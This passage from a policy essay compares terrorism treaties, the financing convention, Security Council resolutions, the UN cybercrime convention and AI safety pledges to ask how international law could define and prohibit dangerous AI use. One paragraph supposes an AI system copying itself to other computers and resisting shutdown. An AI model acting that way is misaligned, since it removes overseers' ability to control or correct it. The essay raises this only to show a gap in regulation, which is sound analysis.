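The United States and China have both accepted the military exclusion. DW's *UN General Assembly adopts first AI resolution* (2024) reported that the United States proposed the March 2024 UN resolution and that China was among its 123 co-sponsors. All 193 UN members supported it.

They have since diverged over whether the UN should work on civilian AI at all. On 12 February 2026 the General Assembly voted 117 to 2 to appoint the 40 members of the scientific panel, according to the United Nations record. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The United States had requested the vote and objected strongly to the panel's creation, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. The panel can only summarise research and may not prescribe policy. It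 also has no military remit, but that exclusion was evidently not enough to win American support.

China joined a statement by the Group of 77 (2026), the bloc of developing countries it speaks with at the UN. The statement welcomed the panel's proposed members and asked that they be chosen with regional diversity in mind. Uruguay's delegate, speaking for the bloc, regretted that anyone had called a vote and repeated its demand for "comprehensive international frameworks that guarantee the fair inclusion of developing countries". "Comprehensive" here refers to which countries take part, and the panel the bloc endorsed leaves out military AI.

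US export policy also suggests that objections to scope will be commercial as well as military. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department issued rules restricting the spread of advanced chips and models, and within four months it announced that it would withdraw them. Gupta and Reddie (2026), in *The LLM Mirage*, note that the department cited the burden on industry and damage to diplomatic relations, but did not discuss the weapons risks the rules were meant to reduce. They attribute this to the lack of a settled definition of the harm. That may overstate the effect of a definition, since a government that wants to sell chips can find a reason to do so under most wordings. But a clear definition would at least have obliged the government to explain why the danger had gone.

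### A crime of using AI to cause mass harm

A treaty could borrow the opening words of the draft terrorism convention and make it a crime to "unlawfully and intentionally" use an AI system to cause mass death or destruction. Three uses of similar technology show where that definition would work and where it would revive the dispute over that convention.

If a criminal gang used an AI agent to break into a hospital network and lock the patient records for ransom, dozens of patients might die because doctors could not see their notes. A court might find that the gang wanted money and did not intend the deaths. Drafters could extend the crime to people who knew that deaths were likely or ignored an obvious risk, but this might also catch a developer who released a model carelessly. They would also have to say how much the AI must have contributed, since another gang might use it only to proofread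 a ransom note. Gupta and Reddie offer a usable test based on whether the system materially reduced the skill, time or resources that the attack required. These are ordinary problems of criminal drafting, and governments are unlikely to defend such a gang unless they have been using it themselves.

Now suppose that a state's cyber unit carries out the same attack on a rival's hospitals in peacetime, under orders that its own law allows. Whether the officers acted "unlawfully" depends on which law the treaty means. If it means the victim's law, or international law, the attacking state would have to prosecute its own officers or hand them over, and few states with a cyber unit would ratify without an exemption. The coordinator's clause from the terrorism talks would exempt the officers, while the OIC's would not if the attack broke international law. Hackers at a civilian intelligence agency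 might be criminals under either clause, since both protect only military forces. If it did not require respect for international law, an exemption like the Council of Europe's would protect the agency, and even a gang working for it, as long as the attack's purpose was national security, and the government that ordered the attack would be the first to state that purpose.

An army at war might use an AI model to choose targets. If it strikes a barracks and kills three hundred soldiers, it has intentionally caused death on a large scale with the help of AI. The laws of war generally permit attacks on enemy soldiers, so the treaty's offence must exclude such strikes if any army is to accept it. A second strike might hit an apartment block because the model mistook it for a depot. The officer who approved it did not mean to kill civilians and would probably escape the new offence even without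 an exemption, though a war crimes court could still examine what precautions the officer took. If a rebel force used the same software, delegates would have to decide whether rebels are "armed forces" or "parties", the question on which the terrorism talks stopped. They would also have to decide whether to hold the officer, the commander or the engineers responsible for the mistaken strike, a problem that negotiators on autonomous weapons have faced separately.

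The definition therefore works best for criminals acting alone and becomes contentious when the user is a state or its armed opponent. Defining the crime by what a system can do avoids some of this dispute. Gupta and Reddie define "AI weaponization" as either the intentional use of a system to cause harm or its "objective immediate capability" to do so. The intent criterion distinguishes a terrorist from a toxicologist who asks the same questions, while the capability criterion covers a system that can design new pathogens, whatever its developer intended. Their definition excludes systems that would need substantial changes, such as a crop-monitoring model that would need retraining to find tanks.

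But their definition also covers systems that create "a decisive asymmetric advantage in conflict", which every army wants from its equipment. Their example is a model that lets a smaller force neutralise a larger opponent's platform. This causes few problems in their own setting, American export controls and disclosure rules, because one government decides whose access to restrict. In a treaty, each government would also be accepting the definition for its own forces.

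Legislators can define a form of AI misuse when none of them wants to commit it. In July 2026 the EU banned AI systems for making child sexual abuse material and sexual images of real people without their consent. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a supplier breaks the rule by marketing a system intended for this purpose, or one that foreseeably produces such material and lacks adequate safeguards. A user breaks it only by using a system for that purpose. For child abuse material, the preamble leaves room for police investigations and compliance testing. These exceptions are narrow because no government claims a wider right to produce the material, whereas many claim a right to use cyber weapons.

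### Research, internal use, open release and development

Besides militaries, laboratories that develop vaccines or search software for security flaws would want exemptions to use capabilities that the treaty treats as dangerous. So would safety testers, who have to try to make a model do what the treaty forbids to find out whether it can. The testers' case is strong, since a ban without an exception for testing would prevent anyone from checking compliance. But an attacker preparing a weapon can describe the work as defensive research, and the early stages may look identical. Licensing named laboratories would be safer than exempting work based on its stated purpose, though it would require a body to issue the licences.

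Existing instruments also exempt much of what happens before release. The Council of Europe's treaty does not apply to research on systems "not yet made available for use", unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The AI Act similarly excludes systems built solely for scientific research, as well as research and testing before a product reaches the market, according to the law firm Browne Jacobson. These exemptions suit a program that screens job applicants, which can't treat anyone unfairly until an employer uses it. But a model that can help design a pathogen is dangerous as soon as its training ends, because an employee could misuse it or a thief could copy it. Under such an exemption, a company could keep its most capable model for its own staff and argue that it had never made the model available. Many of the treaty proposals that Scholefield and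 colleagues reviewed avoid this gap by regulating training.

Developers of open-weight models would ask for different treatment. They publish the numerical values that make up a trained model, so that anyone can run and alter it. After release, they can't monitor how people use the model or recall it, so a treaty that required either would amount to a ban on open release. The EU's 2026 regulation makes some allowance for this by making a supplier's corrective steps depend on how it distributed the system. That is sensible for low-risk models, but for a model that helps a user attack a power grid, the same allowance would exempt the form of release that is hardest to reverse.

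Open models also let poorer countries obtain AI without training it themselves. The resolution that set up the UN panel lists open models among the subjects for the annual dialogue, along with helping developing countries build "high-performance computing and related skills". A cap on training would limit countries that are only beginning to acquire such computers, while countries that already had powerful models would keep them. Governments of the countries still catching up could reasonably ask for a higher limit, a delay or guaranteed access to other countries' models. Their demand would be much harder to refuse if the leading powers had already exempted their own armed forces. The OIC made a similar complaint about established armies in the terrorism talks.

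### Companies that supply both markets

Military exemptions may matter less than their wording suggests if armies buy their AI from the same few companies as everyone else. Vogiatzoglou makes a similar argument about the AI Act. Security agencies may lack the money and skills to build their own systems, and useful AI usually begins as a commercial product. A supplier using the exemption would have to maintain both compliant and non-compliant versions of its system, which might not be profitable. She suspects that the exemption may be more an assertion of power than something governments use in practice.

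The argument is persuasive for duties that a company performs once, before choosing a customer. If a treaty required developers to guard a model against theft during training and to test whether it can design weapons, the army's copy would come from that same model. The argument is much weaker for limits on use. A cyber unit has little use for a model that refuses to look for security flaws, so it will pay to have the refusals removed, which costs far less than training a second model. The AI Act allows for this, because its exemption covers a system that an army uses "with or without modification".

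Many military systems also depend little on the leading AI companies. Gupta and Reddie report that Ukraine's forces run models about a thousand times smaller than the smallest large language models, on hardware roughly fourteen times less powerful than a high-end data-centre chip. They also describe a Chinese-origin dataset for training software to recognise radar and missile components on American and allied destroyers. Rules on suppliers of the largest models would not cover Ukraine's models or this dataset, though neither seems likely to cause a catastrophe by itself.

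If the rules on civilian models were strict, companies building the largest models might use the military exemption to avoid them. A developer could train its most capable model under a defence contract, and neither the EU's rules nor the Council of Europe's would cover that work as long as its purpose was military. A treaty could prevent this by applying its duties to every training run above a certain size, whoever the customer was. Defence ministries would then have to let outsiders see at least some of what their contractors were building.

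## Treaties that cover one method or weapon at a time

Governments disagree about how to define terrorism, but between 1963 and 2014 they adopted 19 legal instruments against it, each limited to a specific subject. The United Nations' *International legal instruments* lists seven on civil aviation, four on ships and offshore platforms, three on nuclear or radioactive material, and one each on attacks against diplomats and other protected officials, hostage-taking, plastic explosives, bombings and financing. Saul notes that most of them avoid the word "terrorism". Governments could try the same approach with AI, leaving "dangerous capability" undefined and writing separate rules on AI help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons and with computer attacks.

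### A treaty on hijacking

In September 1968 the assembly of the International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, asked for a study of how to prevent hijacking. According to the Commonwealth, a group of 13 states prepared a draft treaty the next year, a conference in The Hague adopted the treaty on 16 December 1970, and it entered into force ten months later. The whole process took about as long as the League of Nations spent on its failed terrorism treaty.

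The *Convention for the Suppression of Unlawful Seizure of Aircraft* (1976), as printed in the Irish Treaty Series, covers one physical act. A person on board an aircraft in flight commits the offence by seizing or controlling it through force, threats or other intimidation. An aircraft is in flight from the moment its outside doors close after boarding until one of them opens to let people off. Motive is irrelevant, so a guerrilla, an extortionist and a man escaping a dictatorship all commit the same crime, and a court does not have to judge their causes.

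Suppose a passenger forces an aircraft registered in Japan to land in Kenya and is later found in Peru. If all three countries have joined the treaty, each must make hijacking a crime with severe penalties. Japan must be able to try him because the aircraft is registered there, and Kenya because it landed there with him on board. Peru must either extradite him or send the case to its own prosecutors, "without exception whatsoever". Negotiators later reused that phrase in the draft comprehensive convention.

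This treaty keeps the political offence exception, because extradition remains subject to the other conditions in Peruvian law. Peru might therefore refuse to send the hijacker to Japan on the ground that his crime was political. Such a refusal could end the matter under the League's treaty, but this one requires Peru's prosecutors to take up the case and treat it like any other serious crime. They may still decide that the evidence is too weak, but the government cannot simply give him refuge because it likes his politics.

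The treaty does not apply to aircraft in military, customs or police service. This exemption caused none of the trouble that the exclusion clause did, presumably because it depends on the aircraft and not on whether a soldier behaved lawfully. The treaty defines hijacking narrowly. The hijacker has to be on board, and on a literal reading so does any accomplice, which leaves out a planner on the ground. In 2010, forty years after the treaty, governments adopted a protocol to cover other forms of hijacking, including by "modern technological means".

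### The financing convention of 1999

People who pay for attacks are harder to deal with in this way, since a bank transfer looks much the same whatever it is for. The *1999 International Convention for the Suppression of the Financing of Terrorism*, in the Centre for International Law's text, addresses this in article 2, which makes it an offence to unlawfully and wilfully provide or collect funds, intending or knowing that someone will use them for an attack. The article defines these attacks in two ways.

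The first is an annex listing nine earlier treaties, including those on hijacking, hostages and bombings, and paying for any crime in them is an offence. The second is a general clause covering any other act intended to kill or seriously injure a civilian, or anyone else not taking an active part in an armed conflict, if the purpose is to intimidate a population or to make a government or international organisation do something. A donor who pays for a bomb in a railway station falls under the list, through the bombing treaty, while one who pays for rifles to shoot the passengers falls under the general clause. In both cases the donor is guilty even if the group never spends the money.

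A state may declare that any of the nine treaties it has not joined does not count in its case. Any party may also propose adding a treaty to the list if the treaty is open to all states, is in force and has been joined by at least 22 of the convention's parties. The addition passes unless a third of the parties object within 180 days, but it binds only those that ratify it. Negotiators could therefore leave new methods to be covered by later treaties.

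The convention requires governments to make banks identify their customers and report transactions that they suspect come from crime. Governments may not use bank secrecy as a reason to refuse to help an investigation, and they may not invoke the political offence exception.

The general clause is close to a definition of terrorism, and the legal scholar Yoram Dinstein has called it "certainly the clearest". It also revived the old dispute. A Cambridge University Press chapter, also titled *Defining Terrorism in International Law*, records that Egypt and Jordan declared that armed resistance to foreign occupation was not terrorism under this clause. Syria entered a similar reservation, and 22 states objected to at least one of the three statements. The list of physical acts gave governments less to argue about, but the dispute also affected sectoral treaties. When Burundi joined the 1973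 treaty protecting diplomats, it declined to make attacks on them a crime if the attackers belonged to a liberation movement it recognised.

### Ratifications, one lawsuit and the Mumbai gap

According to the Cambridge chapter, 190 of the 197 eligible states had joined the financing convention by January 2024. The treaty on protected officials had 180 parties, the one on hostages 176 and the one on bombings 170. The nuclear terrorism convention of 2005 had 123. Delegates took seven years to negotiate it and spent the last four arguing about the definition of terrorism, which they in effect left out. Few states have joined all 19 instruments. *Kazakhstan and Turkey are now party to all 19 international legal instruments*, from the UN Office on Drugs and Crime, reports that in 2019 those two became only the third and fourth to do so.

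Ratifications don't show whether governments actually extradite or prosecute anyone. Saul credits the treaties with "functional transnational cooperation" and with repressing much terrorism, but gives no figures. Ukraine's 2017 lawsuit against Russia over money for armed groups in eastern Ukraine is a better sign that the duties have some force. The International Court of Justice's *The Court delivers its Judgment in the case* (2024) reports that the court found, by thirteen votes to two, that Russia had breached the financing convention by failing to investigate people whom Ukraine had reported. The court rejected Ukraine's other claims under that convention by ten votes to five.

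Much of the case depended on the meaning of the word "funds". The convention defines it as "assets of every kind", but Verfassungsblog (2024) explains that the court read this as covering only resources provided for their monetary value, which excluded weapons and training camps. The judges also held that the treaty did not cover a state's own financing of terrorism. Even a concrete term can therefore exclude most of what a government hoped it would cover. Ukraine still got a ruling, because the treaty was in force and the dispute concerned one word in it.

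The 2008 Mumbai attacks exposed a different gap. Gunmen killed people with rifles in several places, including the main railway station, and also set off explosives and took hostages. The sectoral treaties cover the explosives and the hostage-taking, but as Saul points out, none of them makes an attack with small arms a crime. The general clause of the financing convention makes it an offence to pay for such a shooting, but under the listed treaties, carrying one out is an offence only if the victims are diplomats or the attack happens on a ship, at an airport or somewhere else with its own treaty.

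Saul attributes such gaps to "reactive, ad hoc" treaty-making. The United States pressed for the bombing treaty after a bomb at the Khobar Towers in Saudi Arabia killed 19 of its airmen in 1996. In 2010, nine years after the 11 September attacks, governments made it a specific offence to use an airliner as a weapon. A treaty that describes the last attack is easy to agree on because everyone knows what it should cover, but it is out of date once attackers change their method.

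Reaction to attacks cannot be the whole explanation, though, since the Mumbai attacks did not produce a treaty on shootings. Bombing a station or seizing an aircraft is unusual enough that governments can ban it without considering motive. But soldiers, rebels and ordinary criminals all shoot people, so a treaty that covered only terrorist shootings would need the general definition of terrorism that governments lack. The sectoral approach probably works best where the method itself sets the crime apart, which would make it harder to apply to a tool with as many uses as a general AI model.

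### Chemical, biological and nuclear weapons

Some sectoral treaties already cover misuse of AI without mentioning it. The bombing treaty applies to devices that release toxic chemicals, biological agents or radiation, and a 2010 aviation convention makes a cyber attack on air navigation facilities an offence. A person who used an AI system to plan either kind of attack would be as guilty as someone who planned it without AI. Most of the missing rules would apply earlier, to the developers of a model that could help with such attacks.

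For nuclear weapons, those rules may matter less. The 2005 convention makes it a crime to possess radioactive material, or to make a device, with intent to kill or do serious damage. A model might explain how a bomb works, but it cannot supply the uranium, so controls on material are still a major obstacle to building one. Models are more worrying for biological weapons, because a person can grow an organism from a small sample and expert advice may be harder to get than the material. One advantage of separate treaties is that negotiators could set stricter rules for models that help with biology than for those that help with nuclear physics.

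The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 also cover new methods through the general purpose criterion, which bans a material by its intended purpose, whether or not it appears on a list. Under the chemical treaty, every toxic chemical is a weapon unless its holder intends it for a permitted purpose, such as industry, medicine or protection against gas attacks, and holds types and quantities consistent with that purpose. Chlorine, for example, is legal for treating water but not for filling artillery shells. The treaty's lists mainly determine what factories must declare and open to inspectors. The biological treaty similarly covers microbes and toxins "whatever their origin or method of production" if their type or quantity has no peaceful justification.

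If someone used AI to design a new nerve agent, the chemical weapons treaty would ban it, without an amendment, as soon as anyone produced it as a weapon. The AI model itself is harder to cover because it is neither a chemical nor a microbe, and the treaty's ban on equipment applies only to items specifically designed for use with chemical munitions.

The rules on assistance are broader. The chemical treaty forbids its parties to help anyone "in any way" to do what it bans, and they must impose the same prohibition on people and companies in their territory. A firm that knowingly let a poison gas programme use its model would therefore break the law its government must pass. The biological treaty is less explicit, because its ban on assistance mentions only help to states and international organisations. However, each party must also prevent anyone in its territory from developing biological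 weapons.

But if a company sells a general model to millions of people and one of them uses it to make a poison, the company is probably not "assisting" the poisoner in this sense. It doesn't know about him, and its own purposes are peaceful. Under the treaty, quantity partly solves this problem for chemicals, because a laboratory can justify having a few grams of a toxin but not a tonne. Quantity doesn't help with a model, since a single copy serves a vaccine researcher and a poisoner equally well. The general purpose criterion therefore covers weapons that AI helps to make, and deliberate help from those who control an AI system, but it does not limit what the system is able to do.

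Governments could narrow that gap without a new treaty. Parties to the biological convention have used their regular review conferences to affirm that it covers new scientific developments. They could also declare that the duty to prevent weapons development includes testing models for dangerous biological abilities before release. Such a declaration would be weaker than an amendment, and the convention has no inspectorate to check compliance.

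### The UN cybercrime convention

No global treaty covered computer attacks until the UN General Assembly adopted the Convention against Cybercrime in December 2024. Russia had started the process. Meduza's *Russia asked the UN for a treaty against 'extremism'* recounts that Russia was the only member of the Council of Europe that never signed the organisation's 2001 cybercrime treaty, and that it drafted a replacement. Russia wanted to include offences such as extremism and subversion, but the final text creates a short set of crimes. Most are specific acts such as breaking into a computer system, intercepting data and computer fraud, and a few concern sexual abuse and money laundering.

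Negotiators could not keep the whole treaty that narrow, because many governments mainly wanted electronic evidence. Drafting notes from UNODC distinguish the offences "established" by articles 7 to 17 from a larger class that the convention "covers". Walker and Oliveira (2024) explain in *The final call* that governments may collect and share evidence on any "serious crime", which the treaty defines as one punishable by a prison sentence of four years or more. Delegates therefore did not have to agree on which crimes are serious, because that depends on each country's criminal code. But if a government punishes criticism with five years in prison, criticism counts as a serious crime under the treaty, and other countries have to rely on their right to refuse requests that look like political persecution.

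The contested offences remained in dispute. In its statement to the final session, the Russian Federation (2024) complained that the draft left out terrorist and extremist crimes, and cited the massacre at the Crocus City Hall near Moscow that March. It also said Western delegations had earlier told it that such offences could go into an additional protocol. The General Assembly then asked for a draft protocol on additional offences. Postponing the dispute probably helped governments reach agreement, but they now have to take it up again.

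The convention received 72 signatures at a ceremony in Hanoi in October 2025. Three months later, the committee of UN members responsible for it met in Vienna but failed to settle the rules for its future conference of parties. Tennant, writing for the Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime, describes a dispute over whether companies, researchers and campaign groups could attend as observers. The EU, Japan and several Latin American countries wanted broad access, while Russia and the African Group wanted strict vetting. On the last day, the African Group rejected the final compromise from the chair, Brazil's ambassador Eduardo Paes Saboia, who told delegates that cybercriminals were "very happy with the result".

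The treaty's agreed definitions did not protect it from an unrelated procedural dispute. The same dispute could be worse in an AI treaty, because a few companies hold the most capable models and much of the expertise in testing them, and governments without such companies may not want those companies at the talks.

The number of signatories had risen to 96 by 4 December 2026, according to *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse* (Propp, 2026). The United States had not signed. Only three countries had ratified the convention, which needs 40 ratifications to take effect.

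### AI offences in the cybercrime protocol

Governments have submitted proposals for the protocol ahead of a session scheduled for 18–29 January 2027, according to the Austrian Parliament's *Draft EU submission in view of the formal session* (2026). Some would create AI crimes. Anjum and Abdalla (2026), in *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?*, report that Russia's draft covers the criminal use of AI, extremism, public disorder and offences about historical content. It also covers any other intentional unlawful act that does substantial harm through information technology. China's proposal would make it a crime to intentionally spread false information with AI. It would also make firms that supply advertising, payments or technical support potentially liable if they should have known that criminals were using their services.

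Most objections are to the breadth of these ideas. The EU wants any new offence to be clearly defined and specific to computers. Norway opposes new offences where technology does not materially change the nature, scale or impact of the conduct, and the United Kingdom would first ask whether the convention and other existing treaties leave a real gap. According to CADE's *UN cybercrime protocol talks expose disagreements*, Brazil, Nigeria and Ecuador want to continue with a more limited protocol, while the United States doubts that talks should go ahead before the convention is in force.

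Norway's test seems a good one for AI. In the previous section's example, a gang used an AI agent to lock a hospital's records. Anjum and Abdalla note that the convention is neutral about technology, so it already covers the break-in, and a prosecutor would not have to prove how much of the work the AI did. A separate AI offence would require that proof and bring little benefit. China's proposal would do more, but it would require courts in many countries to decide what is false, and governments are likely to disagree about that, much as they disagree about terrorism.

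The convention does little to regulate developers. It criminalises deliberately supplying a hacking tool for use in an attack, but only if the tool is a program designed or adapted primarily for such offences. A general-purpose model that is very good at finding security holes does not meet that description. Governments could use the protocol to require developers to test for this ability, but the published summaries of their proposals are about crimes, evidence and police powers.

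### One model for every sector

Separate treaties can deal with guns and bank accounts because the two are used for different crimes. But a single general AI model may be able to help with both a nerve agent and an attack on a power grid. If each treaty had its own AI rules, the model's developer would face several sets of tests from conferences with different members, and a country might accept the chemical rules but not the cyber ones. Some precautions cannot be divided among treaties. A thief who copies a model gets every ability it has, so a rule on guarding models against theft is as relevant to the chemical treaty as to the one on cybercrime.

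The financing convention suggests a partial answer, because money is as general as any AI model. The convention makes it a crime to supply money for any act on a list, instead of leaving bombings and hijackings to separate financing treaties, and it requires banks to know their customers. An AI convention could list the chemical, biological, nuclear and cyber treaties in an annex, make it an offence to knowingly supply AI services for anything they prohibit, and require developers and data centres to identify large customers and report suspicious use. The financing convention almost certainly doesn't cover AI services already. If "funds" excludes weapons and training camps, it is hard to see how the term could include access to a model.

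This would work better for models that run on a company's own computers than for open-weight ones. A developer that has published a model's weights can't cut off a user's access the way a bank can freeze an account. And the annex could include only dangers that existing treaties cover.

No such treaty covers loss of human control over AI. The sectoral offences all require a person to act on purpose, and the general purpose criterion depends on the holder's intention, but a system might copy itself to other computers and resist being shut down without anyone intending it. Prosecutors could charge an engineer who deliberately released such a system, but the cybercrime convention would not cover developers who had simply misjudged it. Rules for this danger would look more like industrial safety rules, with duties to test, contain and report. Governments would have to write them from scratch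 and decide which systems they covered.

Waiting for attacks before writing rules is also poorly suited to AI. Hijackings were frequent and mostly survivable, so governments could learn from each one and fix the treaty afterwards. If the first serious loss of control over an AI system killed a great many people, even a good treaty the following year would come too late for them.

### Whether to take partial coverage

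Governments have done better on terrorism by agreeing on narrow treaties than by waiting for a general definition. The UN committee that has failed since 2000 to finish the comprehensive convention also produced the treaties on bombings, financing and nuclear terrorism. If its members had refused to discuss these until they agreed on a definition, Ukraine could not have sued under the financing convention. Later negotiators can also build on narrow treaties. The financing convention lists nine earlier ones in its annex, and the UN Security Council relied on the sectoral offences when it described terrorism in resolution 1566 of 2004.

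How much this would achieve for AI depends on which danger is greatest. If the main worry is criminals using models to make weapons or attack hospitals, additions to three or four existing treaties could address much of it. Someone who mainly fears systems that escape control should expect much less, and may reasonably worry that diplomats would spend scarce years on AI protocols to the cybercrime convention and then report that they had dealt with AI.

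Early treaties can also make later ones harder to agree on, as the 1997 bombing treaty did by supplying the coordinator's exclusion clause. A first AI protocol with a broad military exemption could have the same effect on later ones. The chemical and biological weapons treaties are a better place to start because they already prohibit armies from having these weapons, so a rule against AI help in making them would not need a military exemption.

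## Legal duties without an agreed definition

Sectoral treaties bind only the governments that join them. The UN Security Council can act faster and, under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, bind all UN members whether or not they agree. Its resolution 1373, adopted on 28 September 2001, seventeen days after the attacks on New York and Washington, did not define "terrorist acts" but ordered every state to make them serious crimes, freeze the money of people who commit them and refuse those people refuge.

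Recent AI pledges have a similar gap. Companies and governments have promised to control "severe" or "serious" dangers but have mostly left each signatory to decide what those are. Some people expect practice to fill such gaps over time, and they can cite two attempts to show that this happened with terrorism.

### Resolution 1373 and the laws that followed

Saul, writing for The Global Observatory, calls the omission "tactically brilliant". The Council wanted laws quickly, and its 15 members would probably not have agreed on a definition. If they had, other governments might have rejected it. Britain's ambassador, Jeremy Greenstock, said, "What looks, smells and kills like terrorism is terrorism." Most governments were content with the omission because it let them choose their own definition.

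Before 2001 most states prosecuted terrorists for murder, arson or crimes against the state. Afterwards many wrote their first terrorism offences, which varied widely. Saul finds that Iraq's law covers sectarian strife, Egypt's covers public disorder, Peru's covers subversion of the constitution, and Saudi Arabia's covers violations of honour. Some EU countries exclude acts of war from their terrorism offences, but under British and Australian law an armed group that attacks a barracks commits terrorism even if it harms no civilian. The UK Supreme Court held in 2013 that international law allows this. Saul objects that such laws give armed groups less reason to spare civilians, since attacking soldiers makes them terrorists anyway.

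These differences can block extradition where the law requires dual criminality, meaning that the act must be a crime in both countries. They matter mainly for preparation, support and speech, since a bombing is a crime everywhere whatever its name. In 2017 a Spanish court sentenced the rapper Valtònyc to three and a half years in prison, partly for lyrics that it ruled had glorified terrorism, and he fled to Belgium. EU countries normally skip the dual criminality check for terrorism, but the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2020 that the waiver did not apply, because glorification had carried a lower maximum sentence when he wrote the songs. Belgian judges then refused to send him back because the lyrics were not a crime in Belgium. Spain's offence was older than resolution 1373, so the Council did not cause this mismatch, but it did not remove it either.

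A state that refuses extradition may also be unable to try the suspect itself. The sectoral treaties avoid this by making every party punish the same acts. Resolution 1373 required states to bring terrorists to justice, but did not require them to criminalise everything that another state calls terrorism.

Governments also used the new laws against critics. In 2012 an Ethiopian court sentenced the journalist Eskinder Nega to 18 years in prison under a 2009 anti-terrorism law, after he had written about the Arab uprisings and criticised the arrests of other journalists. Political trials existed before the Council acted, but it made abuse easier by requiring states to punish preparation and support as well as attacks. When the definition of terrorism is vague, it is even less clear what counts as preparing for it. The Council's monitoring staff assess national laws but keep most assessments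 confidential, so outsiders cannot easily tell whether they ever object to an overly broad definition.

Saul accepts that the resolution led to much valuable cooperation. The Council probably could not have agreed on a definition and still acted quickly in September 2001. The resolution produced many laws, which differ most where cooperation is already most difficult.

### The narrow definition of 2004

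After criticism from human rights bodies, the Council described terrorism in resolution 1566, adopted in October 2004, five weeks after the school siege in Beslan, Russia. Under this description, an act is terrorism only if it meets three conditions. The person must intend to kill, seriously injure or take hostages. The purpose must be to spread terror, intimidate a population or coerce a government or international organisation. The act must already be an offence under one of the sectoral treaties.

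A bomb in a crowded station would meet all three conditions. The rifle attacks in Mumbai would not, because no treaty made them a crime. Blowing up an empty power station to force a government from office would not meet them either, because the description covers only harm to people. The UN's special rapporteur on human rights and terrorism approved of the narrowness because anyone could look up the treaty offences in advance, and the requirement of intent excluded minor breaches of aviation or shipping rules.

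Saul finds little sign that the description changed national laws. It was not binding, and it came three years after the Council had ordered governments to legislate. In guidance issued in 2020, the Council's monitoring staff encouraged states to adopt the treaty offences but accepted other definitions if they complied with human rights law. A government with a broader law would have given up powers by adopting the Council's description, and it faced no penalty for ignoring it.

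### The Lebanon tribunal

In 2011 the Appeals Chamber of the Special Tribunal for Lebanon ruled that a definition of terrorism already existed in international law. The UN had helped set up the tribunal to try those behind the 2005 bombing that killed the former prime minister Rafik Hariri, and the judges had to interpret Lebanon's terrorism law. They held that terrorism in peacetime was a crime under customary international law, which arises when states consistently follow a practice because they believe they are legally bound to.

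The judges gave the crime three elements. Someone must commit or threaten a criminal act, such as murder, kidnapping or arson. That person must intend to spread fear among the population or to coerce a national or international authority. The act must also have a transnational element, which excludes an attack confined to one country. The judges considered requiring a political motive, but decided that customary law did not yet require one.

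The judges' main evidence was a set of 37 national laws, which they called broadly "concordant". Saul read the laws and disagreed. The 37 include the laws of Iraq, Egypt, Peru and Saudi Arabia, whose definitions have little in common. He also objects that the judges mixed criminal laws with non-criminal ones, and laws on domestic terrorism with laws on international terrorism. They did not mention the laws of about 160 other states, which he thinks diverge even more. They also relied on resolution 1566, although its description covers only treaty offences and their own definition has no such limit. National courts have not followed the ruling in recent major decisions.

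Saul seems right about custom. A shared phrase does not show that governments would convict the same people, even if most of the 37 laws mention fear or coercion somewhere. The tribunal's definition closely resembles the offence in the draft comprehensive convention, but the dispute over that draft was about whom to exempt. The tribunal avoided half of that dispute by limiting its crime to peacetime.

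### Financial standards

Banking rules provide better evidence of convergence. In *The Lexicon of Terror* (2022), Zarate and Watson argued that most governments had quietly adopted a definition of terrorism through the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 countries founded in 1989 to combat money laundering. Zarate used to run policy on terrorist financing at the US Treasury, so he is defending a system he worked on, but the article gives figures that readers can check.

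The FATF applies the term "terrorist act" to the conduct described in the general clause of the 1999 financing convention, which covers violence against civilians meant to intimidate or coerce. It made no exemption for liberation movements. More than 200 countries and territories have promised to follow FATF standards, either as members or through regional bodies. Officials from other governments examine each country's laws, and the FATF publishes the resulting ratings.

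By February 2022 the FATF had published results for 120 countries and territories under its current system. On the standard for criminalising terrorist financing, 31 failed at first, but 11 of those later corrected their laws, which brought the number passing to 100. Five had failed repeatedly, but none had failed because it exempted a political cause.

The FATF may put a country that falls short of its standards on one of two public lists. It asks its members to restrict banking with countries on the "black list". It asks for no specific restrictions on countries on the "grey list", but banks often impose their own. Zarate and Watson cite a 2021 International Monetary Fund working paper, which found that grey-listing reduced capital inflows by an average of 7.6 per cent of a country's annual output. Three other studies found little or no effect, though two of them used no data from after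 2007.

At the UN, some governments insisted on an exemption for struggles against foreign occupation, but they accepted FATF rules that forbid one. Malaysia submitted the OIC's proposal for the exemption, yet in 2015 assessors gave a perfect score to its terrorist financing law, which has no such exemption. Pakistan had reserved the right to armed struggle when it joined the bombing treaty, but by 2019 its law met the FATF standard and contained no forbidden exception. Iran kept its exemption, and in February 2020 the FATF called for full countermeasures against it. FATF members decide by consensus, so Malaysia, Saudi Arabia or Turkey, which also belong to the OIC, could have blocked that call, but none of them did.

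This shows that governments can accept a definition of terrorism when refusing one is expensive, but not that they agree on what terrorism is. The five repeated failures all involved laws or ratifications that covered too little, which suggests that assessors were checking for a minimum. A government could pass and still treat peaceful protest as terrorism under another law. Zarate and Watson acknowledge that a repressive government could abuse the FATF definition, that it leaves the relationship between terrorism and armed conflict unsettled, and that governments apply it differently. For example, the United States lists all of Hezbollah as terrorist, while the EU lists only its military wing. The OIC has kept its position at the UN, presumably because a bank regulation does not oblige its members to extradite a fighter.

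### AI pledges that leave the term to the signatory

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 AI companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to set thresholds at which a model's severe risks would be "deemed intolerable" unless reduced, and not to develop or release a model they could not keep below its threshold. Each company sets its own threshold, though the text suggests consulting outsiders, including the company's home government "as appropriate". A company can therefore keep the promise without ever having to stop developing or releasing a model if it sets the threshold high enough.

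Resolution 1373 tended to produce terrorism laws that were too broad, because a government gains power over other people by defining terrorism broadly. AI companies will tend to define severe risk too narrowly, because a broad definition restricts the company itself. An outside body would therefore need to push companies to widen their definitions, whereas with terrorism it would have needed to restrain governments.

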